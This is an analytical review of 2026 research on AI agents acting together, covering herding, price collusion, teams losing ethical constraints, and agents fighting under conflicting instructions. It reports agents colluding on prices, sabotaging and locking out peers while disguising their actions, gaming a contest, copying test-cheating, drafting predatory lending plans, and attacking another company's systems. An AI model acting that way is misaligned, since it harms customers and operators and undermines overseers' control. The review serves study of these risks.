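In Kohli's model, someone can read the rules and see why the agents sold. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) discusses AI agents whose reasons people cannot understand. Economists have long studied asymmetric information, in which one side of a deal knows facts that the other does not. A used-car dealer may know about a faulty gearbox, for example, but the buyer would understand the problem if the dealer explained it. Brunnermeier's "asymmetric understanding" is worse, because an AI agent may base its decisions on concepts that nobody can translate into human terms, while the agent can learn how people think and respond.

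This would make prices harder to interpret, because investors could not tell what had moved them. It would also weaken central banks, which try to influence markets partly by explaining their plans. Brunnermeier recommends separating markets so that people can fall back on one they understand, and giving central banks simpler and stricter rules. He considers the control offered by circuit breakers and kill switches partly an illusion in these conditions, although a five-second pause worked well in 2010.

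Brunnermeier presents this as a speculative worst case and expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the risks. The argument relies partly on misalignment, because people who cannot understand an agent's reasons cannot check its goals. But an aligned agent could be just as hard to understand, which would make prices just as hard to read. The flash crash suggests that automated trading was already hard to understand when the programs were far simpler. Regulators needed almost five months to explain half an hour of trading, and their explanation missed Sarao.

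### What central banks have seen and what they fear

Central banks gave several warnings in 2026, mostly about things that have not happened yet. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, says that trading firms so far mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but thinks this could change quickly. If agents then respond to the same events in similar ways, they could make prices swing further in a crisis.

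Breeden adds that this is especially likely if the agents' goals drift away from their original ones or from the aims of public policy. Only drift from the original goals would count as misalignment, because a bank may never have asked its agent to protect the market. The Bank of England is therefore running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to learn which features of AI agents lead to herding. It is also considering whether agents should have public goals built in, and whether authorities need a market-wide way to stop faulty AI models from trading. In a letter to Parliament, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Breeden rejected the accusation that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach.

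Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a similar warning in November in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said that traders might rely on a few models trained on overlapping data and so react in the same way, but that firms did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that he also worried that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets. This concern is related to the one about programs that learn to keep prices high together.

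In the speech, Barr said large banks had already found AI agents trying to act in customers' accounts when the banks could not verify that the customers had authorised them. He forecast that agents might also notice a better interest rate, or signs that a bank was in trouble, and move deposits automatically. 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), a report from Hong Kong, adds that Barr thought this could shorten a bank run to minutes. Barr called for banks to confirm that a customer has agreed to each specific action, and for technical limits on what agents can do.

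The Federal Reserve also reported that 87% of the people it surveyed about financial stability named AI as an important risk. This figure is weak evidence about trading agents, because the worries Reuters lists are cyberattacks, complicated borrowing to pay for AI, and a fall in share prices if AI companies earn less than investors expect.

Real banks are safer than those in FRAIL partly because most customers don't get around to moving their money, and automatic withdrawals would remove that protection. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that this inertia, along with technical obstacles, makes a run by AI agents unlikely any time soon. In March 2023, depositors at Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day without AI agents. But before agents could withdraw ordinary savers' money that quickly, customers would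 have to give them access to their accounts and banks would have to accept their instructions. Banks and regulators therefore still have time to decide how quickly an agent may empty an account.

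## Similar AI agents making the same choice at once

Much of the danger in automated markets comes from correlated behaviour, in which many components do the same thing at once because they share a model, data or information. Copies of one AI model tend to respond the same way to the same situation, even if they never communicate. Agents can also come to act alike by copying what they see others do.

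Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of making a bad decision on a given day. On average one agent a day makes it, whether or not the agents are alike. If their decisions are independent, the chance that ten or more make it on the same day is less than one in a million. If the agents are perfect copies facing the same situation, all 100 make it together on one day in a hundred. An engineer who measured only each agent's error rate would see no difference between the two groups.

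### Copies of one model

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of Claude agents. In one, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same moment. Each could choose any name for its branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, over half the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws scenes by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents in this group with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

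A shared branch name does little harm, but the same tendency can clog a shared resource. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They soon wrote background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

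Repeating a request is sensible for a single agent and defeats its purpose only when all the agents do it, much like taking Braess's new road. The agents were arguably aligned, since they were trying to get their jobs done, though few operators would have approved of 30 requests a second. An administrator could have stopped the flood of requests by limiting how often each agent may ask. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but says its success would depend on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. The system's limited capacity partly explains the low number of accepted jobs. Anthropic also does not compare the agents with human users, who repeat requests too when they get no response.

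### Following the majority

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied the second route in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They set up groups of 50 agents running on the same model and had them choose between two opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". One agent at a time saw a list of all the others' opinions and chose which opinion to support. The agents had no memory and could not see their own previous choice.

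Let m be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting opinion B, so that m runs from −1 to 1. For almost all the models and opinions, the probability that an agent chose A was close to:

P(A) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own leaning toward A. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with one another and with an external magnetic field.

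Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses A about 60% of the time, and the group drifts toward nearly unanimous support for A. But if 90% of the group already supports B, then m = −0.8 and an agent chooses A only about 6% of the time. Support for B rises above 95% and stays there, although every agent leans toward A. A group can get stuck like this only if β is above 1 and the leaning is weak enough:

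|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2 the limit is about 0.27. With h = 0.4, the group would therefore return to A from any starting point.

The experiments matched this pattern. Groups of agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B always ended up supporting renewable energy, even when most agents started out supporting fossil fuels. When the choice was between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", evenly split groups moved toward self-identification, but groups that began with 90% support for biological sex classification almost always kept it. Gemma's groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the 100 pairs of opinions, compared with about 60% for a small Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini.

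De Marzo and colleagues then added stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, and later removed them. On the question of gender and sex, 35 stubborn agents tipped a group of 50, which kept its new opinion after they were removed. On fossil fuels, even 225 could not do this. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, the equations give a tipping point of about 15 stubborn agents for a group of 50. In some of the cases De Marzo and colleagues studied, fewer than 10% were enough. An attacker might need fewer still, because agents respond to the opinions they see, and a few noisy or invented agents can look like many.

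Removing the stubborn agents did not undo their effect, so the experiment is a small model of how control might be hard to regain. In the laboratory, though, a researcher can restart the group or hide the list of other agents' opinions. The paper's title also uses "misaligned" in an unusual sense, to describe a group that settles on an opinion it would not have reached from an even split. No operator had asked the agents to hold either opinion, so the experiment does not show agents collectively defeating their operator's intention. Because the agents' only information was the list of opinions, they had more reason to follow the majority than agents that can check facts.

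### The Music Lab with AI agents

People copy one another too. In the Music Lab experiment of 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let participants listen to and download songs by unknown bands. They divided them into separate "worlds", and in eight of these, people could see how often others had downloaded each song. Songs that happened to get an early lead there often became hits, so a song could succeed in one world and flop in another.

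Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated this with 168,480 agents running on 13 models. Each agent chose four titles from 48 new songs, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each model, the 1,440 agents in one world saw nothing about other agents' choices, so their recommendations measured each song's own appeal. In eight other worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw how many recommendations each song had received. In another eight of the same size, they also saw the songs listed in order of popularity.

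In every model's groups, seeing the counts shifted recommendations away from the agents' independent choices. The average shift, on a standard measure of distance between market shares, was about nine times as large as among the original human participants when songs were in random order, and four times as large when they were in order of popularity. With the popularity ordering, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal did for all 13 models.

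The most worrying difference is that errors in which songs became popular tended to fade among people but usually persisted among AI agents, at least for as long as the experiment ran. Hashemi and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each world to see whether the popular songs were becoming more like the ones people or agents preferred on their own. Among people, they were in 15 of 16 worlds. In the worlds that didn't order songs by popularity, for instance, the correlation between a song's popularity and its appeal rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Among agents, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and its average change in the worlds that did order songs by popularity was close to zero.

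More capable models herded less in the Music Lab experiment. GPT-5 strayed about as far from its independent choices as people did from theirs, while the small Gemma 3 4B strayed more than eight times as far. This seems to conflict with De Marzo and colleagues, who report that more advanced models follow the majority more closely. But they compared larger and smaller models of the same family with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum, whereas the models that herded least in the Music Lab experiment were mostly ones that reason before answering. Reasoning may therefore reduce herding even if size alone does not.

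The comparison with people is loose because the human participants listened to music and downloaded it, could sample as many songs as they liked, and took part twenty years earlier. Hashemi and colleagues say that researchers need to run the new version with people before attributing the difference to AI. Letting agents assess 12 songs instead of four reduced the herding but did not eliminate it.

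### High prices without an agreement

Agents that act alike may also benefit themselves at other people's expense. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) studied a simulated market in which four sellers each pay 1.00 per unit. If they compete, each charges 1.33 and earns 0.08 a round. If they priced like a monopoly, each would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20. A seller who cuts the price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 that round. But if the others respond with competitive prices, everyone goes back to earning 0.08, and after two such rounds the seller has lost more than it gained from the cut. Sellers who expect this response have a reason to keep prices high without discussing it.

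In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found that simple pricing programs consistently learned by trial and error, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each action is in each situation and updates it after every round. When one program cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while, then gradually returned to high ones. Other economists, whose work Lee reviews, attribute some results of this kind to programs that stopped experimenting too soon to discover that a lower price would earn more.

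Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose where two local rivals had both adopted pricing software, but not where only one had.

AI agents based on language models can also collude, without long training. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

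*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2023) extends this to financial markets by simulating AI speculators with private information about an asset's value. The speculators learned to trade less aggressively against one another, which raised their profits and made prices less informative for everyone else. In a presentation at a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) explains that this happens in two ways. When prices contain little random noise, the agents use price movements to detect and punish a rival who trades too much. When there is a lot of noise, they wrongly give up on aggressive strategies, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity".

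Agents that plan ahead can do more damage. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes simulations with investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. The AI speculators learned to buy together, which pushed up the price and drew these investors in, and then to sell together at a profit. This coordination is hard to sustain because each speculator has an incentive to sell before the others once a bubble is large. The agents still learned to coordinate without communicating, and they made the market much more fragile when many investors followed the trend.

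### Is an agent that keeps prices high aligned?

A pricing agent told to maximise profit does what its owner asked when it avoids a price war. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for high prices that arise even though no person designed the programs to collude. According to Lee, competition law generally requires an agreement, so agents that merely watch and match one another's prices may break no law. Such an agent is aligned if the developer's rules don't forbid what it does, even though customers, who are not its operator, pay too much.

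The agents that negotiated minimum prices over a private channel may have been misaligned, because most owners who ask for more profit do not want a cartel that could land them in court, and a developer's rules may forbid helping with one. If an owner did want a cartel, it is a case of misuse. The version of Anthropic's game without a private channel therefore supports the claim about aligned systems much better than the more dramatic version with one.

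An agent can also fail its owner in such a market. In Lee's experiment, when GPT-5 nano ran every seller, prices drifted above the monopoly price, and so many customers stopped buying that the sellers lost the benefit of charging more. When models from different makers competed, the Gemini agents did most to raise prices but earned the least of the three models that colluded successfully, because the others charged a few cents less. A court that punished whoever raised the price would therefore miss the sellers who gained most.

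Authorities can still order firms to change their software, so high prices are not a lasting loss of control. But the problem is hard to notice, because investigators of human cartels look for messages or shared intent, as Goldstein points out, and agents that only watch prices leave neither. Telling agents not to collude may help, but the evidence is mixed. Lee cites an experiment in which this instruction made no difference but outside enforcement did. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that GPT-5 mini did respond to such an instruction.

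### What happens when the agents differ

Keppo and colleagues also tested how well collusion persists when sellers are less alike. Most of their agents ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made some agents impatient by telling them to maximise profit over a shorter period, and gave others less information about a rival's past prices.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
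| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more data, one with less | 7% |
| Larger and smaller models, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals and information weakened collusion considerably, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Adding competitors eventually weakened collusion too, although three sellers charged even more than two.

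Lee used models from four different makers, each the cheapest its maker offered, with reasoning at the lowest setting. In markets where all four sellers ran on the same model, Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made, Gemini agents 72%, DeepSeek agents 24% and GPT agents none. Mixing models did not reduce collusion on average. Mixed markets were more collusive than their models' single-model results would suggest if they included Gemini agents, and less collusive if they included Claude agents. Only the mixed market with one seller from each maker was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Regulators who want variety therefore have to consider how the particular models behave together, because the number of makers is a poor guide to collusion.

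### Do models from different makers make the same mistakes?

Kohli's calculation that more providers would add little variety assumes that models from different companies make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

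Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that much of this agreement may only reflect how hard the questions are. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, one might expect both to be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so that their results match on 68%. But suppose both models always get the easy half of the questions right, and each independently has a 60% chance on each of the rest. Their results then match on every easy question and on 36% + 16% = 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall. The extra eight points come from the mix of questions, not from any connection between the models.

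When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty in results from 72 models on 14,042 questions, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. This is the best evidence against the idea that all AI models answer alike. It does not prove that they are independent, because researchers have to estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers, and a blind spot shared by every model would make the question look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated to one another, and their similarity emerged only as the researchers added models from other companies. In a second set of 451 mostly open models, some clustering remained, and it seemed to follow who had made the models and how.

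A hard question might explain why many models get it wrong, but it explains less well why they tend to err in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found this tendency in 15 small models making rough numerical estimates, with a correlation of about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme values. Errors from models in the same family were not distinguishably more alike than those from other models.

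AI agents can fail together because their models share a flaw or because an event is hard for all of them to judge. If every bank's agent misjudges the same event on the same morning, the losses are the same in either case, but the remedy differs. Using models from more companies can help with a shared flaw but not with an event that is hard for every model.

### From laboratory groups to agents in use

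Most of these experiments used very similar agents. In the De Marzo, Hashemi and FRAIL bank-run experiments, all the agents in a group ran on the same model. The agents that chose the same branch name also started at the same moment with nearly the same information. Anthropic expects agents in use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude, but it still expects them to behave much more alike than people would when many of them face the same situation. Hashemi and colleagues gave their agents different ages, backgrounds and tastes in music, and the agents still herded, but a written description is a weak substitute for months of separate experience.

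In real use, agents could be more alike than the number of models suggests. Kohli's figures imply that a few companies serve most users of consumer chatbots. Agents from different makers can also receive the same news, or the same faulty instruction, within seconds. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found that severely conflicting instructions made joint failures about four times as common across a mixed group of models. The study was small and its test deliberately harsh, so it shows that a shared input can make different models fail together, but not how often this happens.

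Field data would settle more than further experiments with identical agents. Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, but Keppo and colleagues note that firms began using language models for pricing too recently for researchers to have large-scale public data. Until they do, the German petrol stations remain better evidence than any of the 2026 experiments of how similar software affects real customers.

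## Divided work and conflicting instructions among AI agents

AI agents can also cause harm together because they do different jobs. When a manager splits up a task, a constraint on the whole task can get lost if the manager doesn't include it in any of the parts.

Suppose a bank wants to earn more from its loans. One agent finds which customers bring in the most revenue, another designs a loan that is easy to extend, and a third plans advertising by postcode. None of these jobs is harmful by itself. But if the most profitable customers are poor households that keep extending their loans and paying late fees, the combined plan is predatory lending, which an agent given the whole job might have refused.

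### Teams of agents compared with single agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. In every task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. In ten tasks, the agents acted as consultants and wrote a proposal for a client. Each of these tasks resembled conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against. The other two tasks were to write a program that recommends news articles and one that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

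The consultancy's agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web search intern, and emailed one another. The communications director wrote the final proposal. AI models then scored each proposal from 1 to 7 on how well it followed the published constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on ethics, while teams did better on business goals. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal scores close to full marks on ethics. But when Shen and colleagues left out refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. On a plan to help a social media company grow, for example, single agents averaged 6.53 and teams 3.41.

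One task was a bank's request much like the example above. A single agent declined to target vulnerable customers and suggested clearer loan terms and financial education instead. A team of agents proposed finding areas with household incomes below $45,000 and selling loans there that customers would refinance every 18 months. Some agents in the team had raised ethical concerns, so the plan also included paperwork to defend the bank against regulators. The single agent's response scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business, while the team's scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

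AI graders might simply reward cautious wording. To check this, Shen and colleagues asked people to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out, without telling the raters whether a single agent or a team had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, a somewhat smaller gap than the AI graders' 0.85 and 0.42. The raters were not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal, so the check does not measure how much people would disagree.

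### How a team loses a constraint

In the transcripts, agents with broad roles tended to raise ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did not consider them. Some agents ignored emails from colleagues who objected and then stopped writing to them, so the communications director heard mostly from agents who had gone along with the request. The team bypassed the objectors without being ordered to, because agents kept writing to whoever was helping with the proposal. Other agents added warnings to a harmful idea instead of rejecting it, so the final plan included both the idea and the warnings.

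The software teams' news program had to choose 50 articles that would attract as many views as possible, with no more than 5% misinformation, although false articles tended to get more views. In one run, one agent wrote in the team's documentation that the program should limit misinformation, but another had written code that ranked articles higher the more false they seemed. Misinformation made up 88% of the recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent's program.

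This looks more like a mix-up than a choice, because the same ranking would be correct for fact-checkers who want to see the worst articles first. If it was a mix-up, better coordination would have prevented it without any change to the agents' values. It is harder to excuse another run in which an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had already written a more balanced method, but approved the proposal anyway.

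### Newer models and better reviewers

The gap between single agents and teams depends heavily on the model. It was similarly large with Claude Sonnet 4. With Opus 4.5, the consultancy gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sepsis gap almost disappeared. The news gap did not shrink, because single agents and teams became more careful by the same amount.

Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap between single agents and teams when they tested OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5 mini's agents often failed to send emails in the right format. OpenAI does not train its models on Claude's constitution, but scoring the proposals by OpenAI's own published rules gave much the same result. The study therefore shows that dividing work can make agents behave worse, but it does not show that this usually happens.

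In a follow-up study, *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on the two software tasks. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers. The sepsis program was supposed to catch 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a perfect program would have had to treat 27 of them to reach 95%, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between missing cases and overspending.

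The table shows how much worse the teams' programs did on safety than the single agents' programs. For sepsis, safety is the share of cases caught, and for news, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis gap (percentage points) | News gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
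| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. An operator who tested a team only on the news task would not have learned about its gap on the patient task.

When agents reviewed one another's work in the original study, they tended to run the existing tests and approve whatever passed. Srinivasan and colleagues tried three stronger arrangements: a dedicated reviewer for each programmer, programmers reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everything. They also tried each arrangement with instructions to look for dangers in the system as a whole. None of these remedies reliably closed the gap, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety.

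Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change anyone's code, worked better. The most reliable remedy was to do this and also have the manager write a document of safety requirements before dividing the work. On the sepsis task, teams with both measures were about as safe as single agents. On the news task, they came within a few points of single agents, except for Opus 4.6 teams, which remained 8 points behind.

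Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished sepsis program on real data, so they discovered fewer of its failures, and were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. These differences statistically account for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the news gap. The study also can't prove that they caused either gap, because the researchers observed which teams ran tests but didn't assign any to do so.

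An agent that stays within its own job is often behaving well, since few operators would want a programming agent that rewrote others' code whenever it disagreed with them. But staying within assigned jobs becomes dangerous when no one is responsible for the whole system.

### Who knows what, and who speaks first

A team can also fail because its members hold different information. In an experiment by Anthropic, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but the facts known to only one agent each favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time.

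The groups in this experiment failed because agents didn't mention what only they knew, or gave way once a consensus had formed. Profit and ethics didn't conflict, and no agent had a reason to hide anything, so the experiment is better evidence than the consultancy case that well-meaning agents can do worse together than alone. However, the harm was only a bad decision.

The order in which agents speak can also change the result. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, had four agents assess 5,760 invented loan applications. The agents played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each read what the earlier ones had written, and the last one decided. The researchers changed only the order:

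| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

Even with the larger Llama model, at least 1,250 applications got a different decision depending on the order in which the agents went. Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did.

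The researchers also tried having all four agents judge applications separately, with a fifth combining their answers. This removed the effect of order, but the small Llama model approved 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with low credit scores, so it could barely tell good risks from bad ones. The larger Llama model still distinguished between them.

Bajaj and colleagues conclude that safety depends on how agents are arranged rather than on their size or alignment, and that larger models make the problem worse. Their figures only partly support this. The difference between the best and worst orders of agents fell from 59 percentage points with the smallest model to about 22 with the larger ones. But agents using the larger models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time, compared with about 90% for the smallest, and almost never corrected an earlier mistake.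 The order of agents therefore matters less in a chain of larger models, though the lender gets hardly any second opinions from it. All three models are weak by the standards of late 2026.

The experiment shows that whoever sets the order strongly influences the outcome, perhaps without knowing it. A lender can at least test several orders before using the system. The researchers did not set out to define the correct decision for each applicant, so the experiment does not show that the loan decisions were harmful.

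### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In the loan experiment, the agents had different priorities but a common task. Anthropic also tested what happens when agents receive instructions that cannot all be carried out. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. It had already seen similar behaviour in real use.

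Agents running on each model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own. Their methods became more aggressive as the conflict went on, and some agents disguised what they were doing.

Each run could end in one of four ways: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; a truce, where all three agreed on a way forward; or no settlement. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or were never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models were settled within two hours. Mythos 5 did best, with 98% of its runs ending in a truce.

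That figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some of the runs one agent locked the others out before it reversed this and made peace. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action faster and do not necessarily coordinate better.

The successful agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Many then removed their harmful code, left written apologies and asked for a person to step in. But in several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program, and the losers abandoned their assignments. One agent looked for measures of speed that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The contests ended the fighting, but the operator had not asked the agents to decide which language to use.

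The conflict resembles the collision over Überlingen, where either of two instructions would have worked if everyone had followed the same one. But here an agent could have stopped and reported the problem. People could also have ended the conflict at any time by shutting down the machines and choosing a language.

### Were these agents aligned?

Anthropic concludes that aligning individual agents does not automatically make them coordinate. The experiment supports this only if the agents were aligned. An operator who asks for a program in a new language presumably does not want sabotage, and one Opus 4.8 agent wrote that it had "behaved badly". The incompatible instructions started the conflict, but the agents' misaligned conduct caused much of the damage.

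The consultancy results have a similar weakness. The web search intern may have done nothing wrong, but the communications director could see the whole proposal. If the proposal violated Claude's constitution, at least one agent broke its developer's rules by writing it.

The sepsis teams are a harder case because they did not clearly disobey anyone. Their operator asked for two things that could not both be done, and a cheaper program that misses more patients is one possible compromise. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard, which assumes that safety should take priority. Most people would agree, since missed cases were fatal according to the task description.

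Agents can also learn misconduct from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents got programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to explain the difficulty if they could not complete the task. In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

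Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six others' work. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents helped, but mainly if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

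The wording of the task was part of the cause. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing any teammate's work. They may have taken this as permission to cheat, even though another instruction forbade it. The spread was also limited, since none of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

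Li (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied agents that traded by email for different owners. Nobody had prompted the agents to misbehave, but Li classified 12.6% of their emails as misaligned. Receiving such an email multiplied the odds of a misaligned reply by 1.65, which would raise a 12% chance to about 18%. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, found that agents that inherited misconduct already under way continued it in 40% to 95% of cases, although they did harm in at most 5% of normal tasks. The study did not demonstrate a cascade that spread by itself.

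This has also happened outside experiments. Großmann describes an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR called it a "misalignment incident". One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task, but wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

These findings are worrying, but they don't show aligned agents causing harm. An agent that breaks an explicit rule after seeing another agent break it is misaligned at that moment, even if it behaved well alone. Vaid's results for Claude Opus 5.5 support this reading. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. A team of such agents would probably have stopped the cheating from spreading. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7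 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Does alignment carry over from agents to teams?

Großmann argues that the alignment of individual models does not carry over to a group of them. If each model's alignment is supposed to justify using it, that alignment has to hold when the model interacts with other aligned models. If people need to test the group separately, the original guarantee did not extend to it. The same problem arises when the group deals with other groups and with institutions, so people have to establish alignment again at each level.

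Großmann's evidence includes the consultancy experiments and the conformity experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, but the two sets of experiments use different notions of alignment. Großmann concedes that none of the cited studies showed beforehand that its agents were perfectly aligned.

A defender of alignment research can reply that being aligned includes behaving well in a team, so an agent that cheats once its colleagues do was never fully aligned and had only passed an easy test. This reply works well against the cheating experiments, where every agent knew the rule and could see that it was breaking it. It is weaker when a manager has divided a task so finely that no agent can tell that anything is wrong. Better values would help such an agent only if they led it to ask what its work was for.

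The experiments show that tests of single agents poorly predict how teams behave, but they have not yet shown that a team can do serious harm while every agent in it remains aligned.

An experiment could test this claim more directly. The researchers would write down the operator's intentions and the developer's rules beforehand. They would choose goals that a team could meet together, because a bad result might otherwise only reflect an impossible request, as it may have in the sepsis task. They would also record each agent's inputs and actions. Judges who did not know how the run had ended would decide whether any agent had broken a rule, given the information it had at the time. Giving the same task to a single agent with the same information and computing power would show whether the task was too hard.

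The agents would not have to be perfect. If an agent breaks no rules in 300 independent trials, its true rate of rule-breaking is probably below 1%. In a team of nine such agents, at least one would break a rule in no more than 9% of runs. If the team caused harm in 40% of runs, misconduct by individual agents could not explain most of the harm. But the trials would have to give each agent the same partial task and the same messages from other agents that it would receive in the team. Vaid's agents seldom cheated when they worked alone, and that record would have been a badly misleading guide to how they behaved in a team.

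## How human oversight weakens

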